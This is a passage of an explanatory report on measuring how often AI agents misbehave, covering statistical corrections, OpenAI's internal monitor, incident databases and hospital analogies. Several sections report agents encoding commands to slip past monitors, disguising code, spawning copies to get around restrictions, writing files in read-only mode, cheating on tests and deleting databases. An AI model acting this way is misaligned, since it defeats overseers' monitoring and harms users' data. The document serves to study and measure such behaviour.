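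Weighting corrects for which episodes the researchers sampled, but not for labelling errors. If a grader wrongly flagged one episode in 4,000, the estimated rate would be 0.025% even if the behaviour never occurred. The definition also counts only cases where the model stated its excuse, so a model that did the same things without stating one would have a lower rate.

Other figures from Anthropic's assessment allow a rough check of the 0.025% figure. A separate classifier flagged Mythos 5 for arguing its way around a constraint in 1.7% to 3.4% of training episodes, depending on the stage. Anthropic put 0.5% of those flagged episodes in a category named "This isn't real". Multiplying the two gives 0.009% to 0.017% of all episodes, which is within a factor of three of 0.025%. The definitions differ, so an exact match would be a coincidence. The two estimates could also share errors because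 both depend on model-based labels.

### When a search finds nothing

The limit of 3 in 5,000 comes from the rule of three. If an event occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

If an automated reviewer reads the runs, it will miss some events, so the upper limit on the rate becomes 3/(n × Se), where Se is the reviewer's sensitivity. Suppose the reviewer searches another million runs and people reject every flag. With a sensitivity of 80%, the upper limit is 3.75 per million. But if the analyst measured sensitivity by planting 20 known cases, of which the reviewer caught 16, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 58% to 92%. At 58%, the upper limit rises to about 5 per million.

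Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour by GPT-5.4 would appear in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would require finding no cases in 100,000 conversations if the reviewer catches every case, or in 125,000 if the reviewer catches 80% of them.

They also needed ratios between rates, which can't be calculated when one of the counts is zero, so they replaced every rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), an adjustment known as Jeffreys smoothing. For zero events in a million runs, this gives a rate of 0.5 per million. That figure is convenient for calculating ratios, but the upper limit of 3 per million is a better guide to how high the rate could be.

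In one batch of 100 test conversations studied by Zhang and colleagues, the ordering agent's quality check reported no failures, while a person who read the transcripts recorded 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the rate here, because with no flags its estimate is zero or negative whatever the specificity. Since the check caught none of the 23 defects, its sensitivity was at most about 13% by the rule of three, and possibly zero. If it was zero, the limit 3/(n × Se) is infinite and the clean search doesn't rule out any rate.

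The check reported no failures in a set of 220 conversations, although a language model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of them. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The language model also scored each conversation, but the developers had not connected its scores or notes to the check. An analyst with access to the logs could have found many of the defects by reading the notes.

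### A confidence interval for 10 runs in 122

When a search does find events, the interval depends mostly on how many. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 3.3% to 13.1%. With small counts this formula is unreliable and can even give a negative lower limit, so Zhang and colleagues use the Wilson interval instead:

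[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives about 4.5% to 14.4% for the institute's runs. Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, meaning that once you know the overall rate, the result of one run doesn't help you predict the next.

Repeated runs of the same task usually violate this assumption. If a task has a misleadingly named target or a password in the wrong file, the agent faces the same temptation in every run. A second run of that task adds less information than a run of a new task would. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With 100 runs per task and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so a million runs give about as much information as 92,000 independent ones.

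The loss of precision can be much worse for rare events. Suppose the vendor finds all 100 deletions in the million runs, with no errors. If the deletions occurred independently, the 95% interval for the expected number would be about 81 to 122. But if they came from five tasks with 20 deletions each, the estimate would rest on only five dangerous tasks, and the interval would be about 32 to 233. Another million runs with a different mix of tasks could easily contain twice as many deletions.

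Researchers can account for similarity within groups by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compares comments from reviews of 82 papers, and comments on the same paper tend to be alike. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the comparisons from each paper together, recalculated the rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, so the intervals include uncertainty about the labels. An analyst could resample tasks in agent logs the same way.

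The choice of group depends on what the rate is for. If the institute's result is meant to represent AI models in general, the seven models are the groups. Mythos 5 took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions. It would be missing from about a third of the resamples, and the rate in those would usually be close to zero. In other resamples it would appear two or three times, and the rate would be far above 8.2%. If the result is only meant to describe those seven models, each model should get its own rate.

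In either case, the 122 runs cover only one or two challenges, so they can't show how much the rate varies between challenges. Repeating the same challenges would narrow the interval for them but provide no information about others. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical models that estimate separate effects for the benchmark, the task and the AI model when the sample is large enough. These statistical models help only if the logs include many different tasks.

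### Combining human and machine labels

People can label a few thousand runs and a model can label millions. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines the two. In the simple version that Lee and colleagues describe, the analyst starts with the machine's rate across all runs and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in a random sample that both have labelled:

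estimate = machine rate in all runs + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Suppose an agent asks a clarifying question in 30% of runs, and an automated reviewer detects these questions with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The reviewer's labels give a rate of 34%. People label 500 random runs and find that the reviewer's rate is four points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30%. Its 95% interval is about ±2.7 points, compared with ±4.0 points from the 500 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the reviewer would take more than 500 additional human labels.

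For the rare deletions, human labels alone on 5,000 random runs give an uncertainty of roughly ±280 events per million. Adding the machine labels by the same method increases it to about ±890, because the sample contains only about five false flags and each one changes the estimate by 200 events per million.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by reducing the influence of the machine labels when they are poor. Fiedler writes it as

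estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate in all runs − machine rate in the sample)

where the analyst chooses λ to minimise the variance. With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the machine. The best value for the deletions is about 0.07, close to the share of flags that are correct, and the interval is then only about 3% narrower than with human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares PPI++ with the Rogan-Gladen correction, and according to Fiedler it finds PPI++ more efficient. PPI++ at least does no harm here, but it can't get much information out of flags that are 93% false.

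Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected machine rate is more precise than a rate from the same number of human labels alone. By their condition, a machine reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% would need a specificity of about 99.995% to improve an estimate of a rate of 100 per million. They tested seven language models on predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a task where the two outcomes are much closer to equally common. None met the condition on that task, though one did on an easier benchmark.

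These results assume that people label runs at random, which is an inefficient way to find rare events. If they read every flagged run and a weighted sample of the rest, the corrected count is 1,080 flags, minus 1,000 false ones, plus the weighted number of missed events. This is the two-stage estimate, and it is much more precise than the one from random labeling.

The weights are essential. Suppose people label a balanced set, with equal numbers of runs with and without a deletion, and the analyst treats it as a random sample. The human rate in that set is about ten percentage points higher than the machine rate, because the machine reviewer misses a fifth of the deletions. If the analyst adds this difference to the raw rate, the estimate is about 100,000 deletions in a million runs, a thousand times too many. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it avoids this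 problem by using separate error rates for events and non-events. It still requires the reviewer's error rates to be the same in the labelled set as in the logs, and deletions that a company has collected or planted may be easier to recognise than those it has never noticed.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

Sometimes a company has two separate lists of events. OpenAI, for example, has compared confirmed flags from a monitor with reports from staff. Neither list is complete, but their overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many events both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

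Suppose users of the coding agent reported 40 of the 100 deletions. If reports and flags are independent, 32 of those 40 should also be among the 80 that the reviewer caught. The analyst can't see the total, but can see that the reviewer found 32 of the 40 reported deletions, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all deletions, the total is 80 ÷ 0.8, or 100. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of events on both.

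The estimate is too low when both lists tend to contain the same conspicuous events. The reviewer and users are both likely to notice a deletion that takes down a website, while nobody may notice the loss of an old table. The overlap might then be 38 instead of 32, and the estimate would be 80 × 40 ÷ 38, or about 84. Between them the lists contain 82 deletions, so the analyst would conclude that only two were missing, when 18 were.

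The estimate can also be too high if the vendor halts a run as soon as the reviewer flags it, because users will then rarely see those deletions and the overlap will be too small. False flags on either list also raise the estimate, because they make a list longer without adding to the overlap. An analyst therefore has to confirm the events on both lists before calculating the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label the same 80 conversations. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate a total, but the formula gives 15 × 9 ÷ 8, or about 17, only one more than the 16 different defects on the two lists. That is probably too low, because both people read the same transcripts with the same written instructions, and defects that were hard for one to see were probably hard for the other. The second person missed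 7 of the 15 defects the first recorded, which is a reason to distrust any estimate made by treating one person's labels as the truth.

The method would be misleading if applied to Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts. The July search found three incidents and the September search found the same three and one more, so the formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4. But the formula always gives the length of the longer list when that list includes everything on the shorter one. The two lists also were not independent, because Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began the September search.

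## What do published alert rates and incident counts measure?

Outsiders rarely have the figures needed to correct for false flags and missed events. Some AI companies publish how many alerts their monitors raised, and several organisations publish counts of incidents drawn from news stories, social media or company documents. An alert means that software flagged a run as suspicious, and a reported incident means that somebody noticed an event and made it public. Estimating how often agents cause harm also requires knowing how many harmful events led to neither an alert nor a report, and in how many runs harm could have occurred.

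### OpenAI's thousand alerts

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can reach some company systems, including the code behind their own safeguards. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session, including the chain of thought and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level, and people review those cases.

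Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of runs. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues hidden aims. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-level alert, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from bespoke or local setups, fell outside the monitor's coverage.

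"Tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 90 million, so the alert rate was between 11 and 50 per million runs. The alerts are a good measure of workload for OpenAI's reviewers, who received about 200 a month, or seven a day. They don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because staff provoked many of them, some of the others may have been false, and the monitor may have missed any number of events.

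Even a correct alert can be hard to classify. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and split code into steps that each looked harmless, but eventually switched to a method that complied with the rules. This run would be included in a count of evasion attempts but might not be included in a count of breaches.

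OpenAI concluded that the wording of its instructions had encouraged the agent, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The total of 1,000 therefore includes runs under both the old and new instructions. The monitor probably also changed during the five months, since OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 until March.

The unmonitored 0.1% of traffic hardly affects the count of moderate alerts. It would need a rate of moderate cases about a thousand times as high as the monitored traffic's to contain as many. But the monitored count at the highest severity level is zero, so a single unmonitored case would raise the total from zero to one. The 0.1% is also a share of internal coding traffic only. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face four months later were taking a cybersecurity test, and a rate for coding agents would have been a poor predictor of their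 behavior.

### The match with staff reports

OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported and found incidents nobody had reported. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If employees reported 50 cases and the monitor flagged all of them, its sensitivity to such cases is at least 94% with 95% confidence, but with only five reports the lower bound falls to 55%.

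Those limits apply only to the kind of case that employees notice. The monitor found events that employees missed, but this doesn't show how many events both missed. Capture-recapture can't estimate that number, because every case on the employees' list is also on the monitor's.

The significance of the match with staff reports also depends on what OpenAI counts as a flag. A monitor that put a low-severity flag on a large share of conversations would easily match the reports, but nobody would have time to read most of what it flagged. The match would be much more impressive if every reported case had triggered an alert that people reviewed, and less impressive if developers had already used those cases to improve the monitor.

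Tarre reports that OpenAI cannot yet measure its monitor's false-negative rate with confidence on open-ended traffic and would need more targeted tests to do so. In a separate test, where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, the latest monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI notes that this test is easier than real deployments in several respects.

The count of zero at the highest severity level has the same weakness. By the rule of three, zero cases in 20 million runs would put the rate below about 0.15 per million, but only if the monitor recognises every case.

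An outsider can conclude that OpenAI's agents sometimes work around restrictions, that the company has fixed some of the causes, and that its monitor has found no coherent scheming. The published numbers don't support an estimate of how often runs go wrong, such as one in 50,000.

### From alerts to incidence

OpenAI could make such a statement possible by publishing a few more figures. The values below are invented, except for the starting figure of 1,000 alerts.

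| Further figure | Invented value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the monitor read | 50 million | 20 alerts per million runs |
| Alerts from red-teaming | 600 | 400 alerts from ordinary work |
| Remaining alerts that people confirmed | 300 | 6 confirmed events per million runs |
| Sensitivity to such events | 60% | 500 events, or 10 per million runs |
| Runs in which the agent met a restriction | 5 million | 100 events per million runs at risk |

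Here the alert rate is twice the incidence per run. If the monitor's sensitivity were 15% instead of 60%, there would have been 2,000 events, or 40 per million runs, and the alert rate would be half the incidence. An outsider who knows only the alert rate can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Sensitivity is the hardest of these figures to obtain, but OpenAI could estimate it from its red-teaming. Every red-team run in which the agent misbehaved is in effect a planted case. OpenAI could publish the number of those runs and the share that triggered an alert. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour that staff thought to provoke.

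The monitor's sensitivity, meaning the share of cases it catches, should be estimated separately for each type of behaviour. OpenAI's agents have encoded commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI acknowledges that some kinds of misbehaviour are easier to detect than others from reasoning and tool calls. If the monitor caught 95% of attempted uploads and 20% of encoded commands, using a single sensitivity for both would give the wrong estimate of how often each occurs.

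### A fivefold rise on X

People without access to a company's logs can collect the transcripts that users publish. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, did this for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.

The search returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A fast, cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and 895 posts scored at least 5. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

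Most of the 698 incidents are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or minor misbehaviour. One scored 8 and none scored 9. The paper defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, but it also counts an incident as "scheming-related" if the AI disobeyed openly.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. To check whether people were just posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with two other counts from X. Posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. A general increase in complaints about AI therefore doesn't explain the whole rise in incidents.

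Errors by the scoring model probably don't explain the rise either. The researchers tested the model on 52 posts that two experts had scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. A test of 52 posts is too small to detect a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which would put about 180 false reports among the 895. But at a constant error rate, false reports would have grown only as fast as the number of screened posts. Subtracting them would leave roughly 34 incidents in the first month and 266 in the last, nearly an eightfold rise.

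The comparisons with other posts don't account for how much people used agents. Several agent products came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, in November. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in daily incidents could come from wider deployment, heavier use, changes in reporting or a greater propensity to scheme. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹²), but the statistical test doesn't show what caused it.

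### How a count can rise while the rate falls

The number of incidents in a collection like this one is a product of three quantities:

incidents counted = exposure × incidence × share of events that reach the count

The following invented figures reproduce the 65 and 319 incidents, although the agents in the example become safer.

| | First month | Last month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
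| Events per 1,000 runs | 1.0 | 0.8 | − 20% |
| Events | 1,000 | 2,400 | × 2.4 |
| Share that somebody posts and the search finds | 6.5% | 13.3% | × 2 |
| Incidents counted | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |

If the number of runs triples, the share of incidents that people report doubles, and the rate of misbehavior per run falls by a fifth, the incident count still rises nearly fivefold. If use and reporting had stayed constant, the same increase would mean that agents had become almost five times as likely to misbehave. Posts on X can't show which explanation is correct, because they include neither the number of runs nor the share of incidents that people post.

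Both could plausibly have grown over the winter. Besides the new products, individual runs may have become longer, since Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October and January. The share that people post depends on somebody noticing an incident, recognising it as significant and reporting it publicly, according to Eastern Eye (2026), which adds that software developers posted most of this year's cases. When one developer's story about a deleted database spreads widely, others may look more closely at their own agents and post what they find.

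Incident counts can also be biased downward. If users get used to agents that ignore instructions, they may stop posting about it, and the count will fall even if the agents are no better. The same bias arises when companies that forbid their staff to share transcripts adopt agents, because they add runs but few reports.

The Centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news, gives the observatory's count for July as more than 300 incidents, nearly twice the number for June. But the earlier study had counted 319 in the month to 12 March. If the counting method stayed the same, the monthly number roughly halved by June and then nearly doubled in July. A change in the method or in public attention seems more likely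 than agents improving and then getting worse again within four months. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, which gave people a new reason to watch for such behaviour.

### Lists that editors compile

The AI Incident Database also relies heavily on news reports. It covers harm and near harm involving all kinds of AI, from deepfake scams to robotaxis. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 109 entries between February and April 2026, and the next edition reports 148 between May and July.

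This increase of about a third doesn't show that AI did more harm in the summer, because the editors add many events long after they happen. For example, Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched back through the local press for earlier incidents. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and shouldn't be used to measure how often harm occurred.

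The categories also change between roundups. The spring roundup lists seven failures by agents and similar software, and puts five cybersecurity cases in a separate group. The summer roundup combines agents and cybersecurity in a single group of 11. The comparable totals are therefore 12 and 11, and comparing 7 with 11 would wrongly suggest a rise of more than half. Several agent incidents from the end of July came after the summer cutoff, so the database recorded a slight fall during a period that ended with the Hugging Face breach.

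Journalists nevertheless use the totals to describe trends. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential for harm had become clearer, then reported that AI incident reports had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the *World Disasters Report* and TIME have used the tracker's output for the same purpose. The tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, so a rise in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

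Two collections can also describe the same event very differently. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include a case in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage of "AWS infrastructure" (AWS is Amazon's cloud business). The AI Incident Database describes the outage as affecting AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for viewing bills, in mainland China. An analyst would rate the outage as much more severe from the first description than from the second. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 of the database's incidents, concludes that such uncertainty is unavoidable and suggests ways for editors to record it.

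METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller list of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 21 from the system cards that Anthropic publishes about its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from unnamed companies. METR chose the 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions in which an agent had cheated. Of the 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards, 13 involve a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because the list depends partly on what companies disclose, a company that published less about its models would look safer.

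METR points out that no agent in the 44 listed cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to get onto the list. METR accepts that companies may have missed, or chosen not to report, much more severe incidents.

The Agent Incident Registry, which contains the Replit deletion, has the most explicit rules. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates, which left 487 records. They recorded how each event became public and whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

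| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that a researcher or company disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. If security researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities, the share would have fallen to about 27%, even though the amount of harm would have been the same.

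This mixture can also create false patterns. Among the records in which a generative AI agent acted, harm occurred in 8% of those with simple assistants and 54% of those with fully autonomous systems. But only 7 of the 83 assistant records were attacks or failures in actual use, compared with 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. Most of the others were vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, so the difference in harm rates doesn't show that autonomy makes agents nearly seven times as dangerous.

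When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some of the groups used in this adjustment contain only one or two records, so the adjustment doesn't establish that autonomy is harmless either. Kumar and colleagues warn that "no count in this paper estimates incidence" and rule out using the counts to rank companies or judge how well safeguards work.

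### What the counts can establish

A collection of incidents can show that a behaviour occurs even when the total number of agent actions is unknown. Critics of laboratory tests argue that researchers provoke scheming with artificial prompts, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. A single authentic case from ordinary use answers the strongest version of that criticism, which is that scheming occurs only in tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call such cases "real-world proofs of existence". In one, OpenAI's Codex acknowledged in its chain of thought that it was in read-only mode, then wrote a file anyway. In another, Google's Gemini was allowed only to make plans but reportedly started a second agent that had permission to edit files.

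OpenAI's monitor also found agents in the company's internal logs that called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. The same behaviour appears in public posts about a different company's models, which makes it less likely that the screenshots in those posts were doctored, although any one transcript could still be fake or lack important context.

The collections are weaker evidence about why agents misbehave. When a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions may explain the more severe harms in their collection better than scheming does. Whatever the reason, the Antigravity case shows that an agent can erase a drive without asking for confirmation.

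NASA runs a similar system for voluntarily reporting aviation safety problems. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says these reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of problems or a stable trend. The reports can still reveal a hazard before it causes a crash. The AI Incident Database lists aviation and computer security as its models, and its stated purpose is to learn from experience to prevent bad outcomes.

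Incident collections can also reveal gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, including destructive commands and unrequested publications, and 87 of those caused actual harm. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for them. The 92 records are a good reason to add tests for such failures, though they don't show that these failures are more common than attacks.

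Incident reports also give developers something specific to look for in their own logs. In one of the cases from X, Claude Code ran "terraform destroy", which removes a whole set of cloud systems, and deleted a live database with two and a half years of students' work. As with table deletions, Anthropic could search the text of its stored sessions for the command, count the times it ran without the user requesting it, and divide by the number of sessions in which Claude Code had access to live systems.

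## What happened when hospitals and road regulators counted harm from routine records?

Hospitals have tried for decades to estimate from patient records how often medical care injures people. Staff keep those records mainly to guide treatment and send bills, so the task resembles searching agent logs for harmful actions. Regulators have less experience with driverless cars, but California's reports on them resemble agent logs in another way, because they counted the times a person took control from software.

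### Three counts of harm in the same hospitals

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm at three large American hospitals. They reviewed the records of 795 randomly selected adults who had stayed for more than 24 hours in October 2004, and counted unintended physical injuries that medical care had caused or contributed to, if the injury led to death or to extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital.

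Three sources together found 393 adverse events. The first was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, which software calculates from the codes a hospital enters, largely for billing, when a patient leaves. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, a structured review of the patient's chart.

At one hospital, a physician-led team also read all of the sampled patients' records, including those from other visits. Classen and colleagues used this review to estimate each method's error rates. At the same hospital, they also tested the Utah/Missouri classification, a longer list of billing codes. The last column below applies the estimated error rates to 1,000 imaginary patients, 332 of whom suffered harm.

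| Method | Events found, three hospitals | Sensitivity, one hospital | Specificity, one hospital | Patients flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% | 98.5% | 29 |
| Utah/Missouri codes | Not counted | 46.6% | 90.1% | 221 |
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% | 100% | 315 |

The chart review found the most events, 161, at the hospital where staff had reported none. Anyone who ranked the three hospitals by voluntary reports would have rated it the safest. Across the three hospitals, staff reported none of the 22 events in the two most severe categories, which include deaths.

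An analyst who relied on the Patient Safety Indicators would report harm to 2.9% of the imaginary patients instead of 33.2%, and a third of the flagged patients would not have been harmed. The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true figure if the analyst knows the indicators' sensitivity and specificity exactly. But if the analyst assumed a specificity of 98% instead of 98.5%, the corrected rate would be 24%, and if they assumed 99%, it would be 40%. When a method misses nearly all cases, a small error in the assumed specificity can therefore change the corrected rate a lot, even for a very common event.

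The three counts add up to exactly 393. Either no two methods found the same event, or Classen and colleagues credited each event to only one method. If there was no overlap, capture-recapture can't estimate the total, because the formula would divide by zero.

Even the detailed review at the one hospital relied on documents, so neither it nor the Global Trigger Tool could find an injury that nobody wrote down. The tool's sensitivity of 94.9% therefore applies only to documented harm. Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find more events than those who read charts afterwards. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool, partly funded the study, and all of the authors had ties to the institute. These connections are a reason for caution about the tool's near-perfect scores, but they are unlikely to explain why hospital staff reported only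 four events.

Overall, 33.2% of admissions involved harm. The older Harvard Medical Practice Study had found 3.9% in New York. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since Classen and colleagues included minor or unpreventable harm. More than half of their 393 events were in the mildest category, temporary harm that needed treatment.

### How the chart review works

Reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, search a random sample of completed charts for triggers, which are entries suggesting something may have gone wrong. A trigger might be an order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. *Evaluation of Global trigger tool as a medication safety tool* puts the number of triggers at 47 to 55. When reviewers find a trigger, they read further to determine whether the patient was harmed and how badly. A physician then has to approve their conclusion.

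The Global Trigger Tool is similar to two-stage sampling of agent logs, with triggers in place of flags, and most triggers are also false alarms. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* describes its use in 44 Sicilian hospitals, where reviewers found at least one trigger in 37.9% of 14,706 records but harm in only 6.6%. Counting every record with a trigger as a case of harm would have overstated the rate almost sixfold.

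Reviewers agree fairly well. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review in which they agreed on 83–94% of judgements, with an average kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Suppose two reviewers read the same 300 charts and each finds harm in 100. With a kappa of 0.65, both find harm in about 77 of the same charts, and each finds harm in about 23 where the other doesn't. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, calls the tool's reliability excellent, which seems generous.

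Agreement within a team also doesn't show that teams in different places apply the same standard. In the American study, the same six people reviewed all the sampled records. In Sicily, 71 teams found harm a fifth as often as the American reviewers. Sicilian patients may have been less ill or better treated, but the charts may also have been less complete, or the reviewers stricter about what counted as harm. The rates alone don't show which of these explanations are right. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) also notes that published rates of harm in hospitals vary widely.

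One hospital can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing itself with its own past. In *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) reviewed 20 random records a month for four years at a 650-bed hospital in Sweden. A sample that small is useful only because harm in hospitals is common. In the July example, the coding agent deleted a table without permission in one of every 5,000 runs. If the vendor read 20 random runs a month, it would expect to find such a run about once every 21 years.

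### What epidemiologists ask of routine records

RECORD is Benchimol and colleagues' checklist for studies of routine health data. The parts that matter most for agent logs are those on the validity of codes, the population covered, how databases are linked and changes over time.

Researchers should list every code or algorithm they used to identify patients and outcomes, and report how well each one works. For example, only a comparison with full records revealed that the Patient Safety Indicators, whose definitions may sound reasonable, missed 94% of the patients who had suffered harm. An agent study would similarly report the reviewer's instructions, the model that carried them out, and the model's sensitivity and specificity on transcripts like those in the study.

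Population coverage concerns who could have appeared in the data. An insurer's database contains only its own customers, so a low injury rate in it may not apply to people without insurance. RECORD requires researchers to describe how much of the database they could access and how they selected people from it. The vendor of a coding agent would similarly have to report how many runs it had deleted, how many belonged to customers who forbid storage, and how many transcripts were unreadable.

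Linkage means matching records of the same person in different databases, such as a hospital's admissions and a national register of deaths. Researchers should explain how they matched the records and how many they lost at each step. Suppose the coding agent's vendor knows of 6,000 runs with access to a live database, and it asks the shops for their database logs to check for unauthorised deletions. It matches 4,500 runs and finds 18 deletions among them. The rate is 40 per 10,000 matched runs, but an analyst who divided by all 6,000 runs would report 30. Even 40 may be too low, because runs may have gone unmatched at shops that keep poor logs, and those shops may also protect their databases poorly.

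Changes in recording can look like changes in harm. American hospitals adopted a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so a sudden jump in a coded injury that month might have come from the new codes rather than a rise in injuries. A vendor can cause a similar jump by replacing the model that reviews its agent's transcripts. An analyst can check for this by running the old and new reviewers on the same transcripts.

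RECORD is a reporting guideline, so a study can follow it and still produce a poor estimate, but readers can then see how poor the estimate is. None of the published alert rates and incident counts for AI agents comes with all four kinds of information.

### California's disengagement reports

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report each year how often the cars' software gave up control. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For cars without a driver, the definition covered deactivations needed to protect the car, its occupants or the public. The definition therefore combined stops by the software with interruptions by a person, which an agent's log would record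 separately.

Companies had to report disengagements and how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile. This gave the reports an advantage over most data on AI agents, but the figures did not allow a fair comparison between companies.

The definition left much to the companies' judgement. If a test driver braked because a cyclist wobbled, the company could decide afterwards that the car would have braked by itself half a second later, so safety had not required the takeover. A lenient decision would improve the company's published rate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the rule more broadly than the regulation did. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules it adopted in 2026 describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that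 read the rule this way would have reported more disengagements than one that followed the regulation's wording, even if their cars drove identically.

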